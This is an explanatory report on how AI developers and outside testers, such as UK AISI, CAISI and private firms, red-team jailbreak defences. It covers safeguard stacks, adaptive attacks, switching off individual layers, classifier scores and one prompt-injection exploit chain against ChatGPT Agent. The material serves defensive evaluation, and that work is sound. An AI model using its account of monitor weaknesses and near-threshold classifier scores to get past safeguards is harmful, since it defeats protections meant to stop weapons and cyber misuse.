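# Joint red-teaming by AI developers and outside testers as a measure of jailbreak defences

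## What is a jailbreak defence, and who tests it?

Joint red-teaming is security testing in which the company that builds an AI model lets selected outsiders attack the model's protections against misuse. It often takes place before release, and the outsiders usually get information that ordinary users never see. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe the results in system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models.

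The protections exist because the large language models behind these chatbots can answer expert questions in chemistry, biology and computer security, and some answers could help a person build a weapon or break into a network. Any measure that stops users from getting such help is a safeguard, or defence. The word "red-teaming" is much older than these models. In the war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, red pieces stood for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). The US National Security Agency brought red-teaming into computer security in the 1980s.

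### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The attacker is the user. In a related attack, prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. Researchers test defences against both attacks in much the same way, and some of the evidence below concerns prompt injection.

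In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it worries less about a single response slipping past one layer of defence, because it hypothesises that a person attempting a biological or chemical attack would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic, by asking what a non-expert would need from a model for it to make a serious difference. The answers would have to be reliable, since a novice cannot check them. They would also have to be specific and detailed, well beyond textbook knowledge, and the model would have to help with the vast majority of the questions that come up along the way.

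An attack that meets all of these conditions is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. In effect, it gives the attacker a copy of the model with no safeguards. Definitions differ on how often the attack must succeed. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, while *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later Anthropic paper by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), requires only a majority of the target queries. An attack that succeeds on six out of ten queries could therefore be universal under the later definition but not the earlier one.

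Concentrating on universal jailbreaks makes the most sense when the attackers are novices. A skilled intruder may need help with only one hard step. In its threat model for cyberattacks, OpenAI prioritizes reusable attacks but also tracks narrower failures that would enable one consequential step.

### The layers of a safeguard stack

Developers now combine several safeguards into what they call a stack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes one in some detail. The card covers three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper version; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

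The first defence is refusal training, in which OpenAI teaches the model to turn down requests for dangerous biological, chemical or cyber help, using a mixture of real user conversations and synthetic examples built from threat scenarios. The other defences are separate from this trained behaviour and are there because it will sometimes fail.

A small, fast model called a topical classifier then scans the messages in every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or cybersecurity, without assessing whether it is harmful. If it finds any, it passes the conversation to a slower monitor that OpenAI calls the safety reasoner. The reasoner classifies the response using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. It is also stricter than the model's own training on some dual-use work, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, such as troubleshooting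 an experiment on a respiratory virus.

Sol and Terra have a further set of classifiers that read the model's activations, the internal numerical signals it produces while composing an answer. When these classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text streaming to the user and refers the conversation to the safety reasoner, which either stops the answer or lets it resume. The activation classifiers were added last, as another route by which conversations reach the reasoner. Because they rely on its decision, a jailbreak that deceives the reasoner defeats them too.

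The remaining layer acts on user accounts. Accounts that cross set risk thresholds go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer, and OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban them. This layer works across conversations, so it can detect a pattern of repeated attempts that no single exchange would reveal. A test that sends prompts and scores the replies will mostly fail to measure this layer.

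Developers put a small filter in front of a larger one to save computation. In one version of Anthropic's comparable system, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier screen all traffic and forward about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive, because a false alarm only uses some extra computation and the user never notices. Errors at the final stage are more serious. The deployable version that Sharma and colleagues built in 2025 raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%; its 2026 successor flagged 0.05% of traffic. Every developer has to balance a defence's strength against refusals and computation, so a measurement of strength means little without the settings that produced it.

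On OpenAI's own test sets, Sol without monitors responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology prompts, and the monitors caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases (80.6% in cybersecurity). If the model and the monitors failed independently, about 0.3% of harmful biology requests would get past both (0.057 × 0.052 ≈ 0.003). OpenAI trains the two layers separately to make their failures less correlated. But the two biology figures come from different test sets, and the estimate fits careless misuse better than a deliberate attack, because a jailbreaker looks for inputs that get past both layers.

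GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, kept this arrangement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the main changes against cyber misuse as stronger refusal training and, for accounts the company rates as higher-risk, a stricter refusal boundary and monitors that take in more context.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to run a fixed list of attack prompts against it and count the failures. Public lists make results easy to compare. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's activation-based monitors, names two standard lists, JailbreakBench and HarmBench.

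Such a list records only what worked on earlier models. The developer may have trained on those prompts or similar ones, and the prompts stay the same when the defence changes. A real attacker who gets a refusal tries something else. In an adaptive attack, the tester does the same, designing the attack against the particular safeguard and revising it after each failure.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team used automated search and human testers to adapt attacks to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap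 between fixed and adaptive attacks. Across a range of prompt-injection defences on a small open model, average attack success rose from 21.7% with the best fixed attack to 41.8% with the best adaptive one. The paper also found that some defences with the best scores on fixed attacks did badly on adaptive ones, with attack success of up to 50%. Testing against a fixed list of attacks can therefore rank defences in the wrong order as well as overstate how well they all work.

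OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much a refusal rate depends on where the test prompts come from. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. On the high-risk biology portion, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Some of that difference is real improvement, and OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training. But because the prompts were aimed at Astra's predecessors, they make those models look worse than they are in ordinary use, as OpenAI acknowledges. They also cannot show what an attacker aiming at Astra would find.

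The company also ran an adaptive test, in which attackers conversed with the model over several turns and adjusted to its answers. The model passes this test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts, a much harder standard than an average. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of eliciting unsafe help, the model would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a test of 100 attempts. The company ran both tests without the monitors, so they measure only refusal training.

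One can reasonably object that adaptive testing is unfair because it pits a defence against a determined expert with unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call it secure if a cluster of processors could beat it in a day. Developers have a more modest goal. OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks and tries to make finding one slow and laborious. An adaptive attack is still the right test for that goal, but the result worth recording is how much work the attack took.

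### The testers, from joint to independent

Adaptive attacks need skilled attackers, and what they can do depends on their access to the model. Security researchers distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and sees outputs, as any user does (some definitions also include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word). With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and can inspect its internal states. Grey-box access falls between the two and includes some internal signals or documents.

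Government institutes work most closely with developers, and the best documented is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes how its red team imitates attackers and passes on the problems it finds. For GPT-5.6, the team worked with OpenAI over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks while the company repaired the system. It had grey-box access, which let it see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the safety reasoner's written reasoning, and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists this kind of collaboration as a key part of the institute's work. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent for security weaknesses, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*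 (2025).

Private red-teaming firms also work jointly with developers. Four of them attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, with similar visibility into the safeguards. OpenAI prefers firms it has worked with over many launches, since they already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks. This familiarity makes the testers more efficient, but it also ties them more closely to the company whose work they are checking.

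In a bounty programme, the developer chooses the target, writes the rules and pays for successful attacks, while participants decide how to attack and how long to persist. For its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A bounty's result depends on who takes part as well as on the defence. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a bounty on one of their later systems, participants sent 569,000 queries, and none found a jailbreak that drew answers to every target question nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

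The most independent testers are academics, nonprofits and hobbyists who work without the developer's help. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests several companies' safeguards under identical conditions and ranks them (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Hobbyists post working jailbreaks on social media, often for systems on which automated attacks have failed. These testers choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they have only the access that any user has, which is black-box for most leading models. When a model's weights can be downloaded, everyone has white-box access, so a tester can be fully independent and still inspect the whole model.

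These groups have no common standard for testing. In 2023 a US presidential order defined AI red-teaming as structured testing, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI". The next year, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public exercises and the research literature. They found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success, and no standard for what to disclose afterwards.

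### Safeguards that are not yet released

A forthcoming safeguard is one that the public cannot yet use. It may be a research prototype that will never ship in its current form, or the near-final configuration of a product weeks from launch. Both run only on the developer's computers, so outsiders cannot test either one until the developer gives them access to send it prompts. The private firms got this access for GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, five weeks before the date on the system card.

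Testing the previous release is a poor substitute for testing the new one. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each, and an attack that fails on the old model may work on the new one, or vice versa. OpenAI also revised its policies and monitors throughout the month in response to the firms' findings, so the version that launched differed from the one they first attacked.

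A prototype can differ even more from the system that is eventually deployed. Anthropic's 405 participants tested classifiers that prioritised robustness and refused far more than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues used automated tests to evaluate the improved classifiers, a different system that was practical to deploy because it had only a modest effect on refusals. The bounty did turn up one apparent universal jailbreak, which proved to be a fault in the surrounding software. The software kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it, a fault that examining the classifier alone would not have revealed.

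## How is a joint evaluation run, from agreement to retest?

A joint evaluation begins when a developer agrees to let outsiders test its system. The two sides settle which harms to test and what counts as a failure. The testers then attack the system and report what they find, the developer repairs it, and the testers attack it again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full account of this process, covering UK AISI's attacks on the company's biological safeguards between May and August 2025.

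### The agreement

Developers take part voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, which is sometimes not enough. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, but dropped the request by October 2026.

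CAISI's agreements are voluntary too. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 (MeriTalk, *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*). On May 5, 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research with the developers, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the administration's AI policy, and a spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

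By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That figure covers more than attacks on safeguards. NIST says developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the models can do. Safeguards must be at least partly switched on to test a defence, and NIST does not say how many of the evaluations tested defences.

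Britain's newer agreements look more like research partnerships. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* in December 2025. Under the expanded partnership, the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas with UK AISI, and they work together on monitoring a model's written reasoning (Google DeepMind, 2025). UK AISI announced an agreement with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's new ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, it covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and how well safeguards contain them. Microsoft will also develop shared datasets and procedures for adversarial testing with CAISI, according to the company's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center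 for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. None of the announcements about Microsoft specifies a model or a testing date.

The American arrangements kept changing through 2026. In June the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for voluntary review, as other large developers already did (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

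OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed a White House accord on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Auditing overlaps with red-teaming but has a different aim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, using deep access to non-public information. An auditor could do much of that without trying to jailbreak the model.

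### Choosing the harms and writing the questions

Once access is agreed, the testers need a narrower target than "misuse". In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), UK AISI explained how it chooses one. It looks first for the largest potential harms, which leads it to chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also favours subjects where a government has expertise that others lack, and avoids duplicating work done elsewhere. The target in the 2025 collaboration was biological misuse, as OpenAI's policies defined it.

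The definition determines what counts as a jailbreak. If the policy permits an answer that a biologist would consider dangerous, obtaining that answer does not count as a failure of the defences. Testers can still argue that the policy is wrong. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with challenging the company's assumptions about threats and the evidence it needed to support them.

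Either the developer or the outside testers can write the test questions. For its own capability tests, UK AISI has subject experts write a rubric for each question, listing what a full or partly correct answer must contain. A language model grades the answers against the rubric, and the institute calibrates the model's scores against those of human experts. For the safeguard tests at Anthropic, the company gave the government teams specific prohibited requests and its criteria for judging the answers. Anthropic says this let the testers concentrate on the most valuable areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses". It also means that every successful jailbreak breaks a rule the company intends to enforce. But it gives the company under test some control over what is tested and how the answers are judged.

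The questions should also suit the attacker the developer is worried about. When that attacker is a novice, UK AISI tries to write prompts as a novice would, for instance by taking them from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems. This matters even if an expert builds the jailbreak, because an expert can phrase requests more precisely, and a model that helps the expert might be much less useful to a novice who later copies the attack.

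UK AISI does as much of the work as it can before it receives the model, because a release date may leave little time afterwards. In this stage, which it calls preregistration, the team writes down the background, the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claim it expects to make, and has the plan and a draft report reviewed. The plan leaves out the final prompts and jailbreaks, since the testers have to adapt those to the actual system. Setting the scoring rules in advance makes it harder for a team to relax its standard of success when its attacks are failing.

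In 2024 the institute aimed for three levels of effort. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results were worrying, a second round with new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming would take another week or two. Full expert red-teaming could take several weeks. The 2025 work with OpenAI took longer, about three months.

Both sides also have confidential information to protect. UK AISI gives each developer and each pre-release exercise a code name, and limits access to named staff. In return, it wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, because a developer that collected the prompts could train on them and spoil the tests for later use. This rule is harder to follow in joint red-teaming, because a developer needs to see a weakness to repair it. In 2024, UK AISI described the problem as sharing enough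 for effective repairs "without revealing our full testing methodology".

### The attack phase

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, when two products were approaching release. ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, came out in July, and GPT-5 followed in August. The team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with biosecurity specialists, who could tell whether a model's answer would really help someone. They were looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them much more access than an ordinary user has, including to safeguards it had not yet released.

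The UK AISI and OpenAI teams met roughly once a week, usually to deal with new issues, and OpenAI's engineers joined them to work on particular problems. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI resumed testing on the new version.

OpenAI built special test configurations in response to what UK AISI was finding, and switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. When an attack on the full safeguard stack fails, the tester may not know which layer stopped it. An attack that gets past an isolated layer shows where that layer is weak, but the tester still has to check whether it works against the full stack.

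The testers examined both individual model responses and the whole product as a user would encounter it. OpenAI found the whole-product tests especially useful. They revealed configuration gaps through which harmful material could enter or leave the system without being moderated. A better classifier would not have helped, because the material never reached the classifier.

### Reports, repairs and retests

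UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The company then triaged them, which means confirming that a fault is real, judging its severity and passing it to the people who can fix it. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of the reports by severity or said whether it rejected any.

To fix the problems, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, such as closing the configuration gaps, and corrected how its systems enforced its policies. It also trained the classifiers further to address the weaknesses UK AISI had found.

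Some of these repairs are easier to verify than others. If text was bypassing the monitor, an engineer can reroute it and check that it now arrives. Retraining a classifier makes it better at recognising attacks like those in its training data, but it is uncertain how far the improvement extends to new attacks. OpenAI improved its monitors using a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI, some found by hand and some by automated search, and measured the improvement on the same set. Testing against this fixed list confirms that the known attacks work less well, but only a new round of adaptive attacks can show whether the repair holds more widely.

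Sometimes a developer decides that a patch is not enough and redesigns the safeguard. Anthropic did this after government testers found a universal jailbreak against its classifiers, changing the architecture to address the whole class of weakness. A redesign costs more and takes longer than a patch, and the testers have to relearn parts of the system, but it blocks more than one attack.

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, described the exchange with companies in a New York Times article that The Star republished: "They try to fix it, report something back to us". With that report, the testers can try variants of the original attack without first having to work out from the system's behaviour whether anything has changed.

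By the end of the OpenAI collaboration, UK AISI judged that the full moderation system had become substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack that evaded it now took sophisticated techniques, and the testers triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI concludes that its usage monitoring would probably catch a malicious person doing the same work, and that the person would eventually lose their account.

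The first part of that conclusion is based on what the testers observed, but the ban is an inference, because OpenAI had switched off account enforcement so that UK AISI could keep working. Whether a real attacker would be stopped in time depends on how quickly the flags lead to a ban and whether the attacker can spread the work over several accounts. Universal attacks were also still possible at the end. OpenAI did not publish how long they took to find, so the improvement cannot be compared with results for other systems.

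### Deciding what to publish

*Frontier AI Auditing* found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, and that standards for this work are only beginning to form. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed report on a working jailbreak would help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards on other companies' models.

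Governments also withhold information. UK AISI publishes some of its research and shares much of the rest only with certain government agencies and companies. In the 2025 case, OpenAI and Anthropic published the findings in their own accounts on September 12. UK AISI's companion piece, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, explains the purpose of the work and refers readers to the companies for the details, so the public learned UK AISI's verdict on OpenAI's safeguards from OpenAI's account.

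### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI to examine whether an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against its own user, whereas UK AISI had examined whether a user could get dangerous biological information out of the system. An agent that can browse the web and use the sites its user has logged into is a valuable target for ordinary computer intruders, even those who don't want any information from the model.

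CAISI used early access from OpenAI to learn how the product was built, then attacked the released version. Its team, which included experts in cybersecurity and AI agents, found two new security vulnerabilities. At first, other protections in the product seemed to make them harmless. After further analysis, the team found a way to combine them with an attack on the AI itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

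CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The fix was quick partly because the fault was a software vulnerability, which engineers can often correct directly once they can reproduce it. A company might need longer to repair a weakness in a classifier.

The case also shows how much a result can depend on when the testers stop. If CAISI had stopped when it first understood the two vulnerabilities, it would have reported two flaws of no use to an attacker. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help with the search, which suggests that an attacker with the product could have done the same.

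### A continuing partnership or a single test

OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer continuing work to a single test before launch. OpenAI's testing with UK AISI continued through two releases, and the collaboration was not tied to any one release. Anthropic's relationship with the two government institutes began with consultations and grew into regular access at different stages of development. Both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the models were deployed, and kept finding vulnerabilities afterwards. Anthropic communicated with them daily during critical phases.

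The companies favour sustained testing mainly because testers get better as they learn the system. Anthropic says it lets outside teams develop deep expertise and find more complex vulnerabilities, though it says single evaluations are also valuable. A team that has spent a month learning how three layers of a stack interact can look for failures that appear only when all three are running. In a single test before launch, testers may spend much of their time learning the basics, and the system may be released before anyone can check the repairs. Microsoft makes a similar case in announcing its 2026 agreements.

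These views come from companies that benefit from the arrangement, since they can repair every vulnerability their partners find. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a controlled comparison, such as one that gave one team a week with a system and another three months. The CAISI case is probably their best evidence, because the testers made the decisive finding by continuing after an apparently harmless result.

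A single test has some advantages as a measurement. Everyone knows which version the testers attacked and how much time they had, so another team could repeat the test or run it on a competitor's model. In a continuing partnership, both the system and the testers' knowledge of it change from week to week. By August 2025, UK AISI knew OpenAI's safeguards far better than it had in May, which should have made new attacks easier to find. New attacks still required sophisticated techniques, which counts in the defence's favour. But OpenAI had spent those months fixing the weaknesses that this team was good at finding, so a new team with different habits might have found attacks more easily.

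A compromise would be to freeze a version at intervals and test it under fixed conditions. The AI Security Institute proposed something similar in 2024, with new tests whenever a model's capabilities pass the previous best, the developer adds major features, or outside researchers find new ways around safeguards. It has also considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the one that will be released. That would give testers more time, but nobody has settled how similar the two models must be for the results to apply to the released one.

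### Private teams and rival developers

Government institutes cannot supply all the testing that developers want. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI as a complement to three other campaigns of internal and external safeguard testing, totalling more than 5,000 hours. The private firms that red-team under contract for OpenAI follow much the same cycle of attacks, reports and repairs, but they lack some of what governments bring. Anthropic singles out governments' knowledge of intelligence analysis and national security threats.

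In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models. Two of these, o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, do not. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to keep them from interfering with the tests. The jailbreak results therefore concern the models' trained refusals and do not show how either company's models and external safeguards would have performed together.

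For its main jailbreak test, OpenAI took 60 prohibited questions from the public benchmark StrongREJECT and presented each in about 20 disguised or altered forms, making roughly 1,200 prompts. An automated grader scored how harmful each answer was. OpenAI reported the average safety score on the most harmful tenth of the attempts, a much stricter measure than an ordinary average. A model that answered 95% of the prompts perfectly and failed completely on the other 5% would average 0.95 overall but only 0.5 on the worst tenth.

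All four reasoning models (the two Claude models had reasoning switched on in most tests) resisted most of the attacks, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, and heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reported this as a better performance by the GPT models. But OpenAI's researchers read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grader mistakes caused most of the gap. The grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had declined indirectly or steered the user towards something legitimate, and Claude gave such answers more often than OpenAI's models did.

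In a second test, each model had to act as a mathematics tutor and guide students without giving away the answer, despite attempts to talk it into doing so. Both o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off. Sonnet 4 in this mode even beat Opus 4 with reasoning switched on, so reasoning did not help in every case.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models also held up better in Anthropic's half of the exercise, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse. Two companies with different tests and opposing commercial interests reached the same broad conclusion, which makes it more credible than either result alone. The ranking of Claude against o3 is much less reliable, since it largely disappeared when people checked the grading.

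Rival developers have the skills and computing power to test each other well, but they start with tests designed for their own systems. In a related evaluation, OpenAI tested whether models keep to their operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. It replayed conversations that its red-teamers had developed against OpenAI models, and Claude did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because the attacks were aimed at its own models, and it warned against treating any of the results as an exact comparison. By the time OpenAI published the results, it had released GPT-5, so its own scores were for models it had begun to replace.

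## What access do testers need, and what does each kind add?

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, neither company saw much more than a paying customer would. A customer whose attack fails can't tell which safeguard stopped it, how close it came, or how useful the answer would have been. Joint testers can find out, because the developer gives them versions of the system, documents and internal signals that the public never gets.

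### Prototypes and unprotected models

Access to an unreleased safeguard lets testers attack it while the developer can still change the design. Testers who receive successive versions, as CAISI and UK AISI did from Anthropic, can repeat old attacks on each new one and measure what the change achieved. Users of the finished product can't do this because they only have access to the current version.

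A prototype may lack the software that will surround it in the product, and joint testers have found serious gaps in that software. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave its four private testing firms a custom connection that behaved much like the product and also sent them internal signals from its safeguards.

A helpful-only model, which has had its refusals removed, gives testers a standard for judging jailbroken answers. A jailbroken model may seem to comply but give an answer too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. Testers can put the same question to the helpful-only model and compare the two answers to see how much useful detail the jailbreak obtained.

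An unprotected baseline also shows whether a jailbreak makes the model worse at its task, as a convoluted prompt can. OpenAI checked this in its own automated testing of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best universal jailbreak the company had found, so the jailbreak barely affected its performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first and on none after OpenAI's repairs. Without the unblocked runs, OpenAI could not have known whether the low success rate was due to the safeguards or to the jailbreak making the model less capable.

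Testers also need a helpful-only model to test a monitor that reads the main model's answers. If the main model refuses every harmful request, the monitor receives no harmful answers, and testers cannot tell whether it would catch one.

Anthropic gave its testers a range of configurations, from unprotected to fully guarded. They could develop an attack against the weakest and then adapt it to stronger ones. If the attack stopped working at one step, the protection added there was the likely reason.

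### Switching off one layer

A tester with only black-box access cannot study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*). A developer can solve this by switching off individual layers of defence, which helps to explain why an attack got through.

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three layers: the model's trained refusals, a monitor that reads the question, and a monitor that reads the answer. The testers send 1,000 attack prompts, and each layer stops 900 of them when it runs alone. If the layers failed independently, about one prompt would get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1). But when the testers run all three layers together, 40 get through, so many of the prompts that get past one layer must also get past the others. To find out which layers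 fail together, the testers switch off one at a time.

| Configuration | Prompts that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Any one layer alone | 100 |
| All three layers | 40 |
| Refusals off | 42 |
| Question monitor off | 44 |
| Answer monitor off | 90 |

Without the refusals, only two more prompts get through, because the monitors stop almost everything the refusals stop. Without the answer monitor, 50 more get through, because no other layer stops them. The last row also shows that 90 of the 100 prompts that get past the refusals get past the question monitor too. The three layers looked equally good when tested alone, but in the stack the refusals and the question monitor largely duplicate each other.

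The same method works for a single prompt. If the full stack blocks a prompt that gets through with the answer monitor off, then only the answer monitor was stopping it. If the prompt stays blocked whichever single layer is off, at least two layers can stop it. If a prompt gets past the full stack, every layer has failed to stop it, and the developer can repair whichever one is easiest to improve.

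An attacker who discovers what the 40 successful prompts have in common will send only prompts of that kind, and will succeed far more often than 4% of the time. Only testing the layers in combination can show whether OpenAI has kept such shared weaknesses small by training its refusals and classifiers separately. The number of combinations grows from eight with three layers to 32 with five. OpenAI also has to build each configuration, and it describes the access it gave UK AISI in 2025 as requiring bespoke work.

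### Documents, live scores and the monitor's reasoning

Testers need the developer's policy to judge whether a dangerous answer is a failure of the safeguards or something the rules permit. Design documents help them decide where to attack. OpenAI says UK AISI used knowledge of the system's design to create attacks. Anthropic gave the government teams a description of its safeguards' architecture, its internal reports on them and a record of known vulnerabilities. Casper and colleagues call access to such information "outside-the-box" access, and argue that auditors who know what a company has already tested can concentrate on what it has missed. Details of an attempted repair also help testers judge whether it worked. But testers who start from the company's list of problems may look mostly for more of the same kind.

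Live classifier output shows testers how narrowly an attack failed. A typical classifier gives each text a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, blocked requests with scores of 0.99 and 0.52 look identical to a user, but a slight change might get the second one through. Scores also help explain why the classifier missed a harmful request. A miss at 0.48 suggests that the threshold is slightly too high, though lowering it will block more legitimate requests. A miss at 0.03 means the classifier failed to recognise the danger at all and probably needs more training.

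Anthropic gave its government testers its classifiers' scores. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's testers saw the classifiers' labels in real time. A label shows what the classifier decided, but not by how wide a margin.

OpenAI's testers could also read the safety reasoner's written reasoning, which may show that the monitor misread the policy, overlooked part of the conversation or accepted a false claim from the user. A score doesn't show which of these errors occurred. But the reasoning doesn't prove what went wrong, since language models' explanations of their decisions often don't reflect how the models made them, as Casper and colleagues note. Testers can check an explanation by changing the part of the conversation it mentions and seeing whether the verdict changes.

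### Exemption from bans, and enough time

Testers who are exempt from account bans can keep attacking the other layers for as long as they have time, but the test then no longer directly measures how well bans work. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers have neither this exemption nor the testers' internal information, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for attackers to reach.

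Query limits also matter, because automated attacks may need many attempts. Google let its outside testers send more queries than its customers could but still capped the number, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight AI companies based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

What testers can do with the other kinds of access depends on how much time they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new methods or repeat failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which binds the companies that sign it, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most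 evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues also say that no leading company appears to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, but that figure looks too low. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outside testers more than five weeks, and UK AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards for about three months. During a long test, however, the model may change so much that the results no longer apply to the released version.

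### Who granted what

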